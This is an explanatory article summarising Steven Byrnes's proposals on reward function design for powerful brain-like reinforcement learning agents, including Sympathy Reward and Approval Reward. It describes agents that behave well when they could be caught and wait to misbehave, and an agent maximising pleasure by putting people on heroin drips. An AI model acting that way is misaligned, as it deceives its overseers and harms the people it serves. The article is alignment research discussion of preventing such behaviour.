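Byrnes thinks nobody knows the right reward function for a powerful agent trained by reinforcement learning. In December 2025 he called the treatments of the question by LeCun and three other prominent researchers "cursory and flawed", though he gave all four credit for having a proposal. He complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

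*Reward Function Design* argues against all rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, which it calls behaviourist. The Prosociality Score Model is one such reward. The paper predicts that these rewards will produce agents that behave well when they could be caught and wait for a chance to misbehave. It proposes that researchers explore rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. According to the paper, human brains work this way. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing outside has changed.

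His July 2026 post tries to turn this into a design. It starts from two rewards that he attributes to the human brain:

- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that people one admires would think well of one. Over time, he argues, it grows into pride in being honest or kind, even when nobody is watching.

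He would leave out the pleasure humans take in an enemy's suffering. Sympathy Reward alone would again lead the agent to put people on heroin drips, because it favours whatever produces the most pleasure. Approval Reward is supposed to counter this by making the agent care about what sort of agent it is.

To build this, engineers might look inside the agent's world model for the concepts it uses to predict human emotions, and connect those concepts to the reward. Byrnes also suggests having the agent watch a lot of video and talk to people who react to what it does. People would still contribute their judgement, by identifying concepts inside the agent and reacting to it in conversation instead of rating frames from 1 to 10.

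Byrnes raises a serious objection to his own plan. People may stay honest because they always face a slight chance of getting caught, and an agent far more powerful than everyone around it would face none. He concludes that some forms of pride would survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly. He hopes for an agent that dislikes being confused, enjoys finding things out, and comes to take pride in telling people the truth.

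He thinks neither freezing the labels nor continuing to update them is acceptable, because new labels can also stop matching what the designers meant once technology has changed the world enough. If he must choose, he leans towards updating them, because human values already work that way.

The plan has no prototype, and its account of the brain is a hypothesis that still needs experimental support. It also assumes a frightening situation where someone has already built a powerful brain-like AI and others will soon follow. Byrnes says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but he calls it his favourite because every other plan he can think of seems worse.
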